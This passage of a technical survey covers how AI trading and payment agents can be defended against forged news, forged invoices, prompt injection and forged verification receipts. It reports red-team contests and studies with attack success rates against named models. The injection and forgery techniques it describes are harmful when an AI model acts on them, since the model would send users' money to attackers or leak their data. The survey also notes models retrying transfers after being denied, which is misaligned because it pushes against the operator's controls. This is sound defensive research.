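In the Emulex hoax, Internet Wire issued the false release itself, so its signature would have been valid and an agent that checked it would still have sold. Internet Wire could have rejected Jakob's email if it had required a signature from Emulex, because he did not have the company's key. In the AP case, the hackers controlled the agency's real account, so any signature that the account added automatically would have covered the false tweet too. A signature could have exposed the tweet only if the AP had kept the key somewhere else.

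Wang and Saxena propose that an agent act only on claims that a responsible issuer has signed, such as a company's filing in EDGAR, the SEC's public database. A filing can still be fraudulent. In May 2015 somebody used EDGAR to file a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon in the name of an invented investment firm, and Avon's shares jumped before the company denied having received an offer. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that the rule would also exclude many first reports of real events, because these usually have no signed filing behind them.

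### Records from the source itself

A record fetched from the employer's payroll provider is better evidence of what the employer paid than a payslip the applicant uploads, because a forger would have to break into the provider's system to change the record. Source-based underwriting checks every item in a file at its source. The lookup has to start from contact details that the operator already holds, because an agent that phones the number on a forged invoice will reach the forger.

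Many false headlines are easy to check against an existing record. The arrest story was so effective because it referred to federal investigators and a trading halt. Exchanges publish halts as they happen, so a few lines of code could check for the halt within seconds. Wang and Saxena point out that a forger who wants to steer an agent in a particular direction needs to claim a definite event, which is also the easiest kind of claim for a defender to check.

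A missing record is much weaker evidence that an input is false than a contradictory one. US companies have four business days to report a chief executive's departure to the SEC, so an agent that found no filing an hour after the news would have learned almost nothing. A record can also be accurate but misleading. Credit bureaus correctly recorded repayments made in the names of people who did not exist, and the exchanges correctly reported the prices that Eisenberg's purchases had pushed up.

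### Independent corroboration

Requiring a second source would have protected an agent from the AP hoax but not from the Emulex hoax. At 1:07 p.m. on the day of the AP tweet, other accounts could repeat the story, but nobody else had a report of their own. An agent waiting for an independent report would still have been waiting at 1:12, when the AP issued its denial. In the Emulex case, a news service ran a headline on the false release at 10:13, before the crash and 43 minutes after Internet Wire issued it, so an agent that only counted outlets would have sold.

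The news service had taken its story from the release, so both reports had the same source. A useful rule would be to trace each report to its origin and count the origins. Wang and Saxena also stress that the independence of sources matters more than their number, since their texts with several invented sources changed 62% of orders even though no real outlet agreed. None of the 15 academic trading designs they surveyed both records where news came from and requires a second source. Wang and Saxena recommend checking claims across separate feeds but have not tested this on their agent with real feeds.

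### Comparison with what the agent already has on record

Plausibility checks are fast because they compare an input with data the agent already holds, such as yesterday's price, its own ledger or a stock's indicators. Wang and Saxena suggest that GPT-4o may have ignored invented indicators because it made such a comparison. But this kind of check cannot expose a false report of an arrest, because nothing in a table of past prices contradicts the report.

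The threshold for such a check is hard to set. In TradeTrap's price attack, a rule that rejected any price more than 50% below the last one would have caught the false quotes for Microsoft and Apple. The same rule would have rejected genuine quotes for Emulex, which traded 59% lower after 16 minutes. An agent could instead check another feed before trading on an extreme price, which does little harm when the price is real.

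The market's reaction can make a false story look true. An agent that read the false Emulex headline and waited to check it against the share price would have seen the price collapse, but the sellers had no more information than the agent did. Wang and Saxena sketch a trust score that combines the agent's indicators, a table of company names and agreement between sources. They haven't tested it, and the score would need to give little weight to price moves that came after the story appeared.

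### Whether a model can tell from the text alone

Wang and Saxena's claim that no filter can separate a fabricated report from a genuine one of the same form concerns a filter $D$ that reads one text $x$ and returns 1 to flag it or 0 to pass it. It has no access to other sources or to the agent's market data. The claim is certain only for identical texts. For texts that are merely similar, a standard result in statistics gives the limit:

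$$P(D=1\mid \text{fake})-P(D=1\mid \text{genuine})\;\le\; V$$

A filter's detection rate minus its false positive rate can't exceed the total variation distance, $V$. This distance measures how different fake texts are from genuine ones, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). A filter can catch 90% of fakes and wrongly flag only 5% of genuine items only if $V$ is at least 0.85. If forgers imitate reporters so well that $V$ falls to 0.1, a filter that catches 90% of fakes must also flag at least 80% of genuine news.

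The argument therefore depends on how large $V$ is in practice, and Wang and Saxena's evidence is thin. It consists mostly of the test in which an arrest story stopped working once they removed its source or its urgency. This test is relevant to $V$ because real reports contain the same cues. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*. They took 1,826 paragraphs of real financial news and had GPT-4.1 alter each one slightly, by changing a number, reversing a direction, exaggerating the tone or inventing a cause. Financial experts checked the results. Fourteen models then read single paragraphs and judged whether each was true.

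The best model judged paragraphs in isolation correctly 53.6% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Showing models a few worked examples raised the best score only to 56.7%. When they received the original beside the altered version, they named the type of alteration correctly in 85% to 97% of cases. Naming the type is a different and probably easier task, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure exactly how much the original helps. The results do show that the models could recognize the edits when they had the original for comparison.

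Another result appears to contradict this. Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task*, won a contest built on Jiang and colleagues' benchmark with 95.4% accuracy on one test set and 96.3% on the other. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models by training them further on labelled examples from the contest. Before this training, the models scored between 49% and 56%.

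In one example, a true headline reported that Hilton's shares had risen 11.2% since its last earnings report, and the false version changed this to 0.6%. Nothing in the false version reveals the change, so it is surprising that even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, reached 96% in development tests.

Hoang and Nguyen found that their trained system's errors clustered on stories it had not seen in training, in either the true or the false version. The simplest explanation is that the model relied on memory, though Hoang and Nguyen do not interpret the result that way. If the training data contained the true Hilton headline, the model could recognise 0.6% as a change. GPT-4.1 wrote all the false versions, so the model may also have learned its habits. Neither ability would help with breaking news from another author, which has no earlier version to remember. The contest result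 is therefore weak evidence against Wang and Saxena's claim, and the near-chance scores support the claim for small, careful edits. Cruder fakes may well be easier to detect.

### Keeping untrusted data from issuing commands

Many well-known defences stop an input from acting as a command but don't check whether it is true. Databases have worked this way for decades. If a customer types a database command into the surname field, a well-built program stores it as a surname and never runs it, but doesn't check whether the surname is real. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that ordinary code should protect agents in a similar way, and that designers should treat the model itself as an untrusted component. It reviews eleven real attacks, and in the two it describes in most detail, planted instructions made agents leak private data.

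*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's CaMeL applies the idea to agents. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as an amount or an account number. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. Before every tool call, a small program inspects the call and the labels, then allows or denies the call.

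In an invented example, a user asks such an agent to pay the invoice in today's mail. An instruction hidden in the invoice cannot add a second payment, because the plan already exists and the model that reads the invoice cannot change it. It can only change a value that the plan uses. Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule that covers this, which allows a payment only if neither the recipient nor the amount came from untrusted text:

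$$\text{Always}\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient untrusted} \lor \text{amount untrusted})\big)$$

| Content of the invoice (illustrative) | Separate models, no rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden order to make an extra payment | No extra payment | No extra payment |
| Forger's account number | Agent pays the forger | Blocked |
| Supplier's real account number | Agent pays the supplier | Blocked |

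The rule does not distinguish a forged account number from a genuine one and blocks both, so the agent can pay someone only if it gets the number from a trusted record. This is why, in tests by Choi and colleagues, strictly tracking every value stopped all the forged data but let the agent complete only 36.5% of legitimate tasks.

A trading agent that follows the news cannot avoid the problem this way. Its plan might contain the step "if the headline reports serious bad news, sell". If the second model reads a forged report of an arrest, it correctly classifies the report as serious bad news, and the agent sells. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that fixing the plan secures which steps run and in what order, but untrusted content can still influence the values that decide which branch the plan takes. Forged and real headlines are both labelled "untrusted", so a rule based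 only on labels must either allow both or block both.

Other researchers have found the same limit. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that, with CaMeL's policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks of one class succeeded on one model. With the checks on, none did, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. In the few attacks that still succeed against systems of this type, either a document directs a payment or the agent quotes hotel reviews word for word, which the benchmark's text matching counts as a successful attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* interprets these cases as a limit of the whole approach because they remain in four independent systems, though the hotel review cases look more like a scoring flaw. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) regards tasks in which untrusted content must drive the action as the deepest open problem in the area.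 The current solution is to ask the user for approval, which tires users and gives the attacker a person to deceive.

CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, which is reasonable for a personal assistant but not for a bank's telephone agent, because the caller may be a thief. In a multi-agent system, one agent may receive another's message as a trusted request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an email agent whose planning model received an injected instruction this way and leaked private information.

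CaMeLoT examines the whole plan before any tool runs and can reject a plan that lacks a required step. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team's agent that must confirm which computer is affected before disconnecting it. An operator could similarly reject any plan that pays a new account before a confirmation step. The rule guarantees that the step occurs, but the value of the confirmation still depends on whom the agent asks.

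### Pramāṇa and what it leaves unproved

An agent can also misreport a correct source. After TradeTrap's price attack, one agent reasoned as though it still owned nine Apple shares that it had sold. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a standard record that would expose such errors. For each important claim, the record would include what the agent claimed, which source it used, and when, so that ordinary code could repeat the check.

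The proposal distinguishes four types of claim:

| Type of claim | How code checks it |
|---|---|
| Measurement, such as a debt ratio | Fetch the source record and compare the value |
| Citation, such as a clause in a lending policy | Fetch the document and look for the quoted words |
| Inference, such as "qualifies for tier 2" | Apply the named rule to the stated premises again |
| Analogy, such as similarity to an earlier case | Compute the similarity again |

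Each check returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". The record contains a digest, a fingerprint of the source's content, so anyone who repeats the check can tell if the source has changed. In Kadaboina's insurance example, an applicant qualifies for a cheaper tier with debts below 40% of income, a credit score of at least 700 and no claims in three years. The agent issues a measurement of the applicant's figures, an inference from them and a citation of the policy.

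If the agent had claimed to hold nine Apple shares, code would have compared the claim with the ledger and rejected it, but a similar check would pass a forged payslip. If an applicant uploads a forged payslip for 33,400 yuan a month and the agent records that figure with the upload as its source, the code fetches the upload, finds 33,400 and returns "verified". Kadaboina acknowledges that the Pramana protocol assumes honest sources. If an attacker invents a source at an address they control, the attack is "observable under Pramana but not prevented".

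The format could be more useful against forged metadata. When an agent receives a note that the finance department has checked a new account, it can currently only believe the note or ignore it. With a signed record, it could repeat the check. However, the record includes a hint about where to repeat it, and a forger could point that hint to their own server. To prevent this, the operator would need a list of accepted addresses, which Kadaboina's design permits.

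Kadaboina's evidence concerns the bookkeeping. A model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach, examined 38,563 states and found no violation of rules such as "a claim shown to a user has an audit entry". The main models contained only two claims and at most six audit entries. The reference software passes 84 tests. These checks don't show whether the records would catch fraud or satisfy a regulator, and Kadaboina says the legal question is open. His list of relevant rules includes the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7, which has been superseded.

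When a language model performs the inference check, repeating the check may give a different answer, so an auditor can only use the record to compare the two answers. Kadaboina's one experiment examined an alternative, having models review other models' work, on 100 programming problems. He says the experiment does not validate his protocol.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose that one item in every 1,000 is a forgery, and that a filter catches 90% of forgeries but also flags 5% of genuine items. Among 10,000 items there are 10 forgeries, of which it flags 9. It also flags about 500 of the 9,990 genuine items. The share of alarms that are real is

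$$P(\text{forged}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.9\times 0.001}{0.9\times 0.001+0.05\times 0.999}\approx 1.8\%$$

or about one alarm in 57. This is why staff who clear such alarms by hand may stop reading them, as with FinVault's guard models. Improving detection barely helps. A filter that caught every forgery would raise the share to only 2.0%, whereas cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to about 15%. Wang and Saxena suggest that a text filter would be a material improvement if it halved the attack's success rate at a false positive rate of at most 5%. At these odds, that filter would still produce almost nothing but false alarms.

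The share also depends on how common forgeries are among the items that the filter reads:

| Forgeries among items screened | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |

If forgeries are more common among items that would change a decision, such as an unsourced report of an arrest that would trigger a sale, an operator can therefore gain a lot by screening only those items.

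A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's. If another filter with the same error rates also flags an item, the probability that the item is forged rises from 1.8% to 24%, and a third independent alarm raises it to 85%. If all the filters make the same mistakes, the probability stays at 1.8%.

Kadaboina's experiment shows that reviewers can be far from independent. Three calls to the same small Claude model, at the setting that removes most randomness, gave identical verdicts and wrongly flagged 51% of correct programs. Three different Anthropic models, deciding by majority, wrongly flagged 27%, and a trio from three vendors wrongly flagged 47%. Each group caught 98% of the faulty programs. The groups' models also differed in capability, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of variety.

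The Anthropic trio's false positive rate was 5% on one set of problems and 42% on another. The difference arose partly because some programs labelled correct contained real faults that the standard tests had missed. A news filter's measured false positive rate can be inflated in the same way if some articles labelled genuine contain errors.

The action an alarm triggers matters as much as how often the alarm is right. If each alarm only starts an automatic lookup in an exchange's list of halts, 500 unnecessary lookups in 10,000 items add very little work. If each one blocks a trade or sends a customer's payment to a person for review, the same filter is probably unusable.

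### The cost of waiting for confirmation

Every check takes time in which the price may move. For an owner who already holds a stock, the choice between selling now and checking first depends on how likely the report is to be true. Let $p$ be that probability, $L$ the extra loss per share from waiting if the report is true, and $C$ the loss from selling at once if it is false. Selling at once is better on average when

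$$pL>(1-p)C,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{C}{C+L}$$

In a hypothetical case, a stock trades at $100 and an agent that sells immediately gets $97. If the report is true, the price will fall to $90 by the time the agent has checked it, so $L$, the loss from waiting, is $7. If the report is false, selling immediately loses $3, because the owner has to buy the stock back at $100. The agent should therefore sell immediately if the report is more than 30% likely to be true.

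Now suppose hundreds of other agents sell on the same headline, and the owner gets only $92. Waiting then costs only $2 if the report is true, and selling costs $8 if it is false, so the threshold rises to 80%. The more agents react to the same feed, the less an owner gains by joining them. In the Emulex crash, an owner who sold at the low of $43 and bought back at the close lost almost $63 a share, while one who waited for the trading halt lost nothing.

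An agent that owns nothing and is considering buying on good news faces a different trade-off. If it waits, it may miss a gain, but it won't lose money it already has. A rule that requires confirmation before any purchase therefore protects it with little downside, and is particularly useful because false good news changed more orders than false bad news in Wang and Saxena's tests.

Owners can also have an agent act only partially on a doubtful input. Wang and Saxena suggest that an agent should reduce the size of its order as its uncertainty about a source grows, so that a doubtful report leads to a small sale instead of a full one. They have not tested this either, and it requires the model to estimate its own uncertainty sensibly.

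Loan files and supplier payments usually leave time for checks. An invoice due in 30 days leaves time to phone the supplier on a number already on file, and a lender can usually wait a day to get the record from the bank itself. Urgent transfers are harder to check because honest customers sometimes need the money to move within minutes, and fraudsters claim the same urgency.

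## Transaction limits, approved payees and trading halts

When there is no time to check a claim, an operator can still limit the loss from a wrong decision. A cap on payment size applies whether or not the reason for the payment is true, so it works even if nobody detects the forgery. Operators usually enforce such caps in an authorization layer, ordinary program code between the agent and a tool that allows or denies each call by fixed rules.

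### How the layer decides on one payment

In an invented example, a company lets an agent pay invoices of up to $1,000 each and $2,000 a day. The money can go only to accounts on an approved list, and each payment needs a one-time code from the company's purchasing system. The agent's tool call contains an amount $a$, a recipient account $p$ and a code $k$. The layer computes

$$\text{allow}=(0<a\le c)\;\wedge\;(p\in P)\;\wedge\;(s+a\le D)\;\wedge\;(k\in K)$$

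where $c$ is the cap per payment, $P$ the list of approved accounts, $s$ the total already paid today, $D$ the daily limit and $K$ the set of unused codes. If any condition fails, the payment does not happen.

| Call (illustrative) | Paid earlier today | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $400 to an approved account, valid code | $500 | Allow |
| $400 to the account on a forged invoice | $900 | Deny: account not on the list |
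| $1,050 to an approved account, valid code | $900 | Deny: over the cap |
| $900 to an approved account, valid code | $900 | Allow |
| $300 to an approved account, valid code | $1,800 | Deny: daily total would be $2,100 |
| $50 to an approved account, used code | $1,800 | Deny: code already used |

The layer has to add each payment to the daily total as soon as it allows the call, or two simultaneous calls could both be checked against the same total and pass. It also needs its own copy of the total, the list and the codes. If it took the total from the agent's ledger, a forger who altered the ledger could reset the limit.

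Because the layer does not process the conversation, a persuasive story cannot influence it, but it would also approve the money mule's transfer to her own savings account.

### 4,371 attacks on a payment agent

The largest test of such a layer comes from its developer. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports on a public contest run between March and August 2026 by APort Technologies, which Uchibeke founded. Participants competed for $6,500 by trying to make an agent at a simulated bank send money to a forbidden recipient. They made 4,371 attacks in 1,128 sessions.

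Uchibeke then replayed the attacks on 14 models from eight companies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each attack was replayed only at the policy level the participant had written it for. Some replays contained only the participant's last message, and others contained the whole series. One setup carried out every transfer the model requested, while the other used code to check the request against the policy first. 225,964 runs finished.

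| Level | Policy | Runs in which the model alone requested a payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any recipient, up to $50,000 | 10.9% |
| 2 | Three approved recipients, up to $2,500 | 3.0% |
| 3 | One approved recipient, up to $500, daily cap | 0.1% |
| 4 | One approved recipient, up to $1,000, daily cap, audit code | 79.4% |
| 5 | No payments | 25.3% |

The Level 4 instructions told the agent to process documented transfers to the approved recipient, and nearly all its requests named that recipient, so the 79.4% is not a sign of weak models. At Level 5, the instructions told the model to call the transfer tool and said a guard would intercept the call, so Uchibeke bases the main comparison on Levels 2 to 4.

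| Levels 2 to 4 | Model alone | Behind the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a payment request | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The layer evaluated 25,640 transfer calls at these levels and denied 187 of them. It denied 148 because the recipient was not on the list, 17 for an invalid amount, 13 for exceeding a limit and 9 for a missing audit code.

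The model alone sent money to a forbidden recipient in about 0.18% of runs, but very few people account for that rate. The 140 payments came from 24 of 790 sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. Five of the 14 models made no forbidden payment, and no single attack worked on more than five models. A professional gang with more time might succeed much more often than these participants, or might find no more attacks that work.

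### Forged verification receipts

Most of the 140 payments came from one technique, in which participants typed text that imitated the output of the bank's own recipient check, as though it had already approved the payee. This happened in 103 attacks from eight sessions, all at Level 2. The imitation output is forged metadata, like FinVault's fake confirmations.

When the models received the whole conversation, the forged receipts led to a forbidden payment in 111 of 1,441 runs, or about one in 13. Uchibeke recorded only two other forbidden payments at Level 2 in these whole-conversation replays. When the models received only the last message, the receipts led to a forbidden payment in one of 532 runs. Seven models paid at least once, including GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.

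The receipts never worked in the 1,234 runs with the layer in place. The code compared the recipient's account with the approved list and did not read the receipt. An operator can do the same for other checks by having code repeat the check or look up its result, instead of letting the model infer from text that the check took place.

The two setups do not cover exactly the same models. The receipts deceived both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but neither was run through whole conversations with the layer in place. Across the 68,970 combinations of model, attack and replay type that Uchibeke ran in both setups, there were 105 forbidden payments without the layer and none with it.

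### What the zero establishes

Uchibeke counts a payment as forbidden if it succeeds and the recipient is not on the policy's list. The layer denies every call whose recipient is not on that list, so a result other than zero would have required a fault in the code or a way around it. Uchibeke acknowledges this for Level 5, where the policy allows no payments at all, but treats the result for Levels 2 to 4 as a measured effect, even though the same reasoning applies.

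Uchibeke calculates that the true rate of forbidden payments could be as high as 0.38% per session, since zero failures in 790 sessions gives an upper bound of 3/790. This figure describes how likely similar attacks are to expose a fault in the layer, not how likely a thief is to get money from a bank that uses it. In the test, the code worked on every call it received and did not block the agent's permitted payments.

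Those 25,370 runs with permitted payments are harder to interpret. Each followed a message from someone trying to trick the bank, but Uchibeke did not judge whether any of the payments had a legitimate purpose. The test included no honest customers, so it gives no false positive rate. Uchibeke discloses the conflict of interest and has released the runs and scoring code, so others can recompute the main counts. Uchibeke planned a human check of about 300 runs but did not complete it.

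### A bound on the loss

An operator can work out the largest possible loss before any attack. If the agent can pay at most $c$ at a time and make at most $r$ payments an hour, and it takes $T$ hours until somebody notices and stops it, the loss $L$ satisfies

$$L\le c\times r\times T$$

| Cap per payment | Payments per hour | Hours until stopped | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 20 | 12 | $120,000 |
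| $100 | 20 | 12 | $24,000 |
| $500 | 2 | 12 | $12,000 |
| $500 | 20 | 1 | $10,000 |

Faster detection helps as much as a lower cap, without hindering honest payments. The layer's denials are an easy signal to monitor. At Level 5 of the APort test, models often called the transfer tool again after a refusal, making 9,385 denied calls in 4,960 runs. An operator could suspend an agent after its third denial in an hour.

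A daily limit $D$ usually gives a much lower bound. If the twelve hours cross midnight, a $2,000 daily limit allows a loss of $4,000 instead of $120,000. But the bound applies to each customer's limits separately, so a bank whose agent serves 5,000 customers, each with a $2,000 limit, could lose $10 million in a day unless it also caps the agent's total.

Without a cap, an agent can lose its entire balance. In February 2026, according to the consumer-finance site Finder, a trading bot named Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small cryptocurrency tip and instead sent everything it held, which it valued at about $250,000. No forgery was involved, but a cap on each transfer would have limited the loss, as it would in a fraud.

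Trades need a different calculation because an agent that buys shares still owns something of value. If a rule limits a position to $2,000 and the price falls 10%, the owner loses $200, and the most they can lose is $2,000. Losses on a short sale have no maximum because the price can keep rising, so the rule has to limit both the size of the position and the accumulated loss.

The bound fails if the forger can change its terms, as a forged payslip does when a loan cap depends on income.

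### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, has required US brokers to build limits of this kind since November 2010, before language models could trade. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) describes the rule's preset credit and capital limits. The rule also requires controls that catch orders that appear erroneous because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker has to review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive has to certify them.

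On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million because its limits did not stop any orders. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new software on seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, which still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When 212 customer orders reached that server, the old code kept sending orders to the market after those customer orders had been filled.

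Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customer orders were complete, but the router never received this information, so it kept repeating its orders, like the agent with a frozen ledger. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short about $3.15 billion more. It eventually lost roughly $10 million for each minute of this trading.

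Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account that collected these trades, but had not connected it to the software that sent orders. The positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit. Knight's risk-monitoring tool depended on people to watch it, raised no automatic alarm and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. Knight's systems had also sent employees 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

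Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to make the same mistake, which increased the losses. An emergency stop, or kill switch, would have let them disconnect the router before looking for the cause. Such a halt can also be automatic, as it was in the simulated market with 400 agents.

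In an earlier accident, in October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because of false data. The firm had run a disaster-recovery exercise with test data over a weekend, and one trading desk mistakenly kept quoting prices based on that data on Monday morning. Knight fixed the system but did not review its other controls, and the SEC later criticised it for treating each incident so narrowly.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its market access rule (SEC, 2013). Brokers still make related mistakes. *Market Access Rule*, published by the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, lists several, including unreasonable limits, temporary increases that brokers never reverse, and separate control systems whose combined exposure nobody assesses.

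### Payments that pass every rule

Even when software enforces the limits, a forger can take small amounts for a long time. If an operator reviews only payments above $50, a false bill for $45 a day costs $16,425 in a year without exceeding any cap. The bound still holds, but $T$ is now a year. To shorten it, somebody has to compare payments with records from outside the agent, such as each supplier's statement of account.

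A payment can also satisfy every rule and still have a false purpose. An approved supplier may bill for goods it never delivered, or a customer may claim a refund for a parcel that arrived. Approved-payee lists and transaction limits cannot detect either. Accountants guard against the supplier's false bill by matching each invoice to a purchase order and a delivery record before payment. An authorization layer can enforce the same check, as long as the agent cannot create the purchase order or delivery record itself.

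Forgers can also target the approved payee list by posing as a supplier and asking the company to update the supplier's bank details. If the company does so, payments to the forger will pass the payee check. The list offers little protection if the agent that reads the request can also edit the list. Calling the supplier on the number already on file also helps here, as does a waiting period before the first payment to a new account.

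### Payment mandates

A list of approved payees suits a company with regular suppliers better than a shopping agent, which may need to buy from a shop its user has never heard of. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to set limits on such an agent that other companies can check. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorized. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it.

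If the user is present, they approve the final basket and payment on a screen that no language model controls. A user who will be away signs *open* mandates in advance, which set limits such as a maximum amount or a list of merchants. The agent later signs *closed* mandates for one basket, and the merchant and the payment companies check them against the limits. Each closed mandate contains a fingerprint of the basket that the merchant signed, so a thief cannot attach the approval to another purchase.

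AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing injected instructions is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. It relies on the limits in the mandates to contain the damage. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early test of the protocol, found that mandates protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning that leads to it.

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) measured that gap using AP2's sample software and Google's small Gemini Flash-Lite models. The attacker was a merchant who could write only product descriptions and similar text.

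| What the merchant's text does | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Instructs the agent to look up another customer's payment methods | 90% of 50 runs |
| Instructs the agent to alter the basket, its price or the payee | 56% of 50 runs |
| Falsely claims, for example, that the cheaper product is discontinued and a dearer one replaces it | 73.3% of 90 runs |

These figures show what a persistent attacker can achieve, not a typical success rate. The researchers reworded the instructions over three rounds, which raised the first attack's success rate from 32% to 90%. The 73.3% comes from a newer model than the other two results. On the older model, the false claim worked 23.3% of the time.

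The false claim also worked on all 17 Google models tested, and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 41% of runs. It worked on Claude Opus 5 in only 1.2%, often because the model tried to check availability first. When Google's consumer assistant read the claim on a web page, the two most effective wordings each changed its recommendation in all 12 trials. Without the claim, its recommendation never changed.

An agent that believes a false claim still buys a real product at its advertised price, so every signature is valid. Limits in the mandate help only if they cover the type of manipulation used. Louck and colleagues applied AP2's limits to manipulated purchases made by 27 models.

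| Manipulation | Cases | Effect of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Payment redirected to another account | 634 | List of allowed payees rejects all |
| Price raised from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | Cap at the requested price rejects all |
| Extra item added, same total | 597 | Neither limit rejects any |
| Dearer product chosen | 567 | Tight cap rejects all, generous budget does not |

The researchers propose additional checks. Code would compare the basket with what the merchant displayed, which catches the extra item. If the user has set no budget, the agent would also have to ask before buying anything more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request. This rule flagged all 68 manipulated purchases in their test. As with the APort layer, the design of the test made that result nearly certain, because every promoted product cost more than the alternative. The rule would not flag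 a poor product that a merchant promotes at the lowest price.

### Approval by a person

If an agent asks the user to decide, the forger may be able to mislead the user too. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to AP2 and demonstrates one that ends with the user's own signature. A user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. The merchant claims in its terms that the purchase may need a limit of up to $80 and that the payee will be decided at checkout. Another agent is supposed to warn the user about such changes, but a software update has loosened its instructions, and it accepts the merchant's explanation.

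The approval screen openly shows the $80 ceiling and the lack of a payee restriction, but presents both as leeway for the checkout. The user approves, and the merchant later charges $80 for the same camera. The demonstration shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how many people would approve.

Aviv and colleagues propose a remedy that is mostly ordinary code. The approval screen would show the exact maximum, state that no payee restriction applies, and refuse a maximum above the user's own limit. The merchant could still quote a higher price, but its text could not justify raising the maximum.

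Approval requests, like false alarms, can tire people. If a company's agent makes 200 payments each working day and one in 1,000 is fraudulent, an employee who must approve every payment will see about one fraud a week among 1,000 payments. Stating a budget reduced such requests in a test by Louck and colleagues. Among 24 honest purchases where the more expensive product was the right one, their rule required confirmation for all 16 without a stated budget and for none of the eight with one. A company could require approval only for new payees and unusually large amounts, and let the layer handle the rest.

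### What retail brokers provide and disclaim

Rule 15c3-5 does little to protect a customer from an agent that loses the customer's own money, because an order the account can pay for does not exceed any credit limit. The customer depends on the safeguards the broker offers. Finder compared the public disclosures of five companies that let retail customers use trading agents.

| Platform | Safeguards that Finder lists | Responsibility for the agent's decisions |
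|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Separate account that the customer funds, notification of each trade, disconnection at any time | Customer; Robinhood does not supervise or audit outside agents |
| Public | Agents stay inside Public's own system, and the customer approves each one before it starts | Customer |
| SoFi, with Composer | Customer sets the trading rules and can test them on past prices | Customer |
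| Coinbase for Agents | Separate sub-account, limits on capital, assets and trade size | Customer |
| Webull | None specific to agents; the agent connects to the main account | Customer; Webull accepts no liability for automated decisions |

The last column hardly varies, so the differences in safeguards matter more. In this comparison, only Coinbase for Agents offers caps on trade size. Robinhood's separate account limits the loss to what the customer has put in, but one forged headline could still lead the agent to trade that whole balance. Its notifications speed up detection only for customers who read them. A Webull customer's whole account may be at risk.

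None of these safeguards checks whether the information behind a trade is true. If an agent sells because of a false report, the broker has carried out an order that the customer authorized the agent to give. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation doesn't cover the resulting loss. It replaces up to $500,000 of missing assets per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash, when a US broker fails, but it doesn't cover bad advice or a fall in an investment's value.

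FINRA's 2026 report says firms need a framework for supervising agents, according to Finder. The report does not settle who pays when an outside agent makes the decision. House Democrats put that question to the SEC in their June letter, and Finder had found no public reply.

Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity-verification company Nametag, told Kiplinger that banks treat a purchase by an authorized agent as the customer's responsibility. His company sells a partial remedy, so he has an interest in emphasising the problem. Kiplinger names American Express as the only card provider that offers protection against an agent's mistaken purchases. Painter advises customers to give an agent its own bank account with a small balance, which caps the agent's spending as long as the account has no overdraft or automatic top-up.

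## How an incident is reconstructed

Limits can keep a loss small, but someone still has to find its cause. If a company's agent pays a stranger, the cause could be a forged invoice, a software fault, a mistake by the model or a stolen password. Each cause needs a different fix. If a thief used a stolen password, for example, filtering the company's mail would not stop the thief from using it again.

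*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes AI incident analysis as still nascent. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan propose a method for agents based on accident investigation in aviation and other fields. They sort causes into three groups. System factors are choices the developer or operator made in advance, such as the training data, the standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information in the particular case. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted. The term does not assume a human-like mind.

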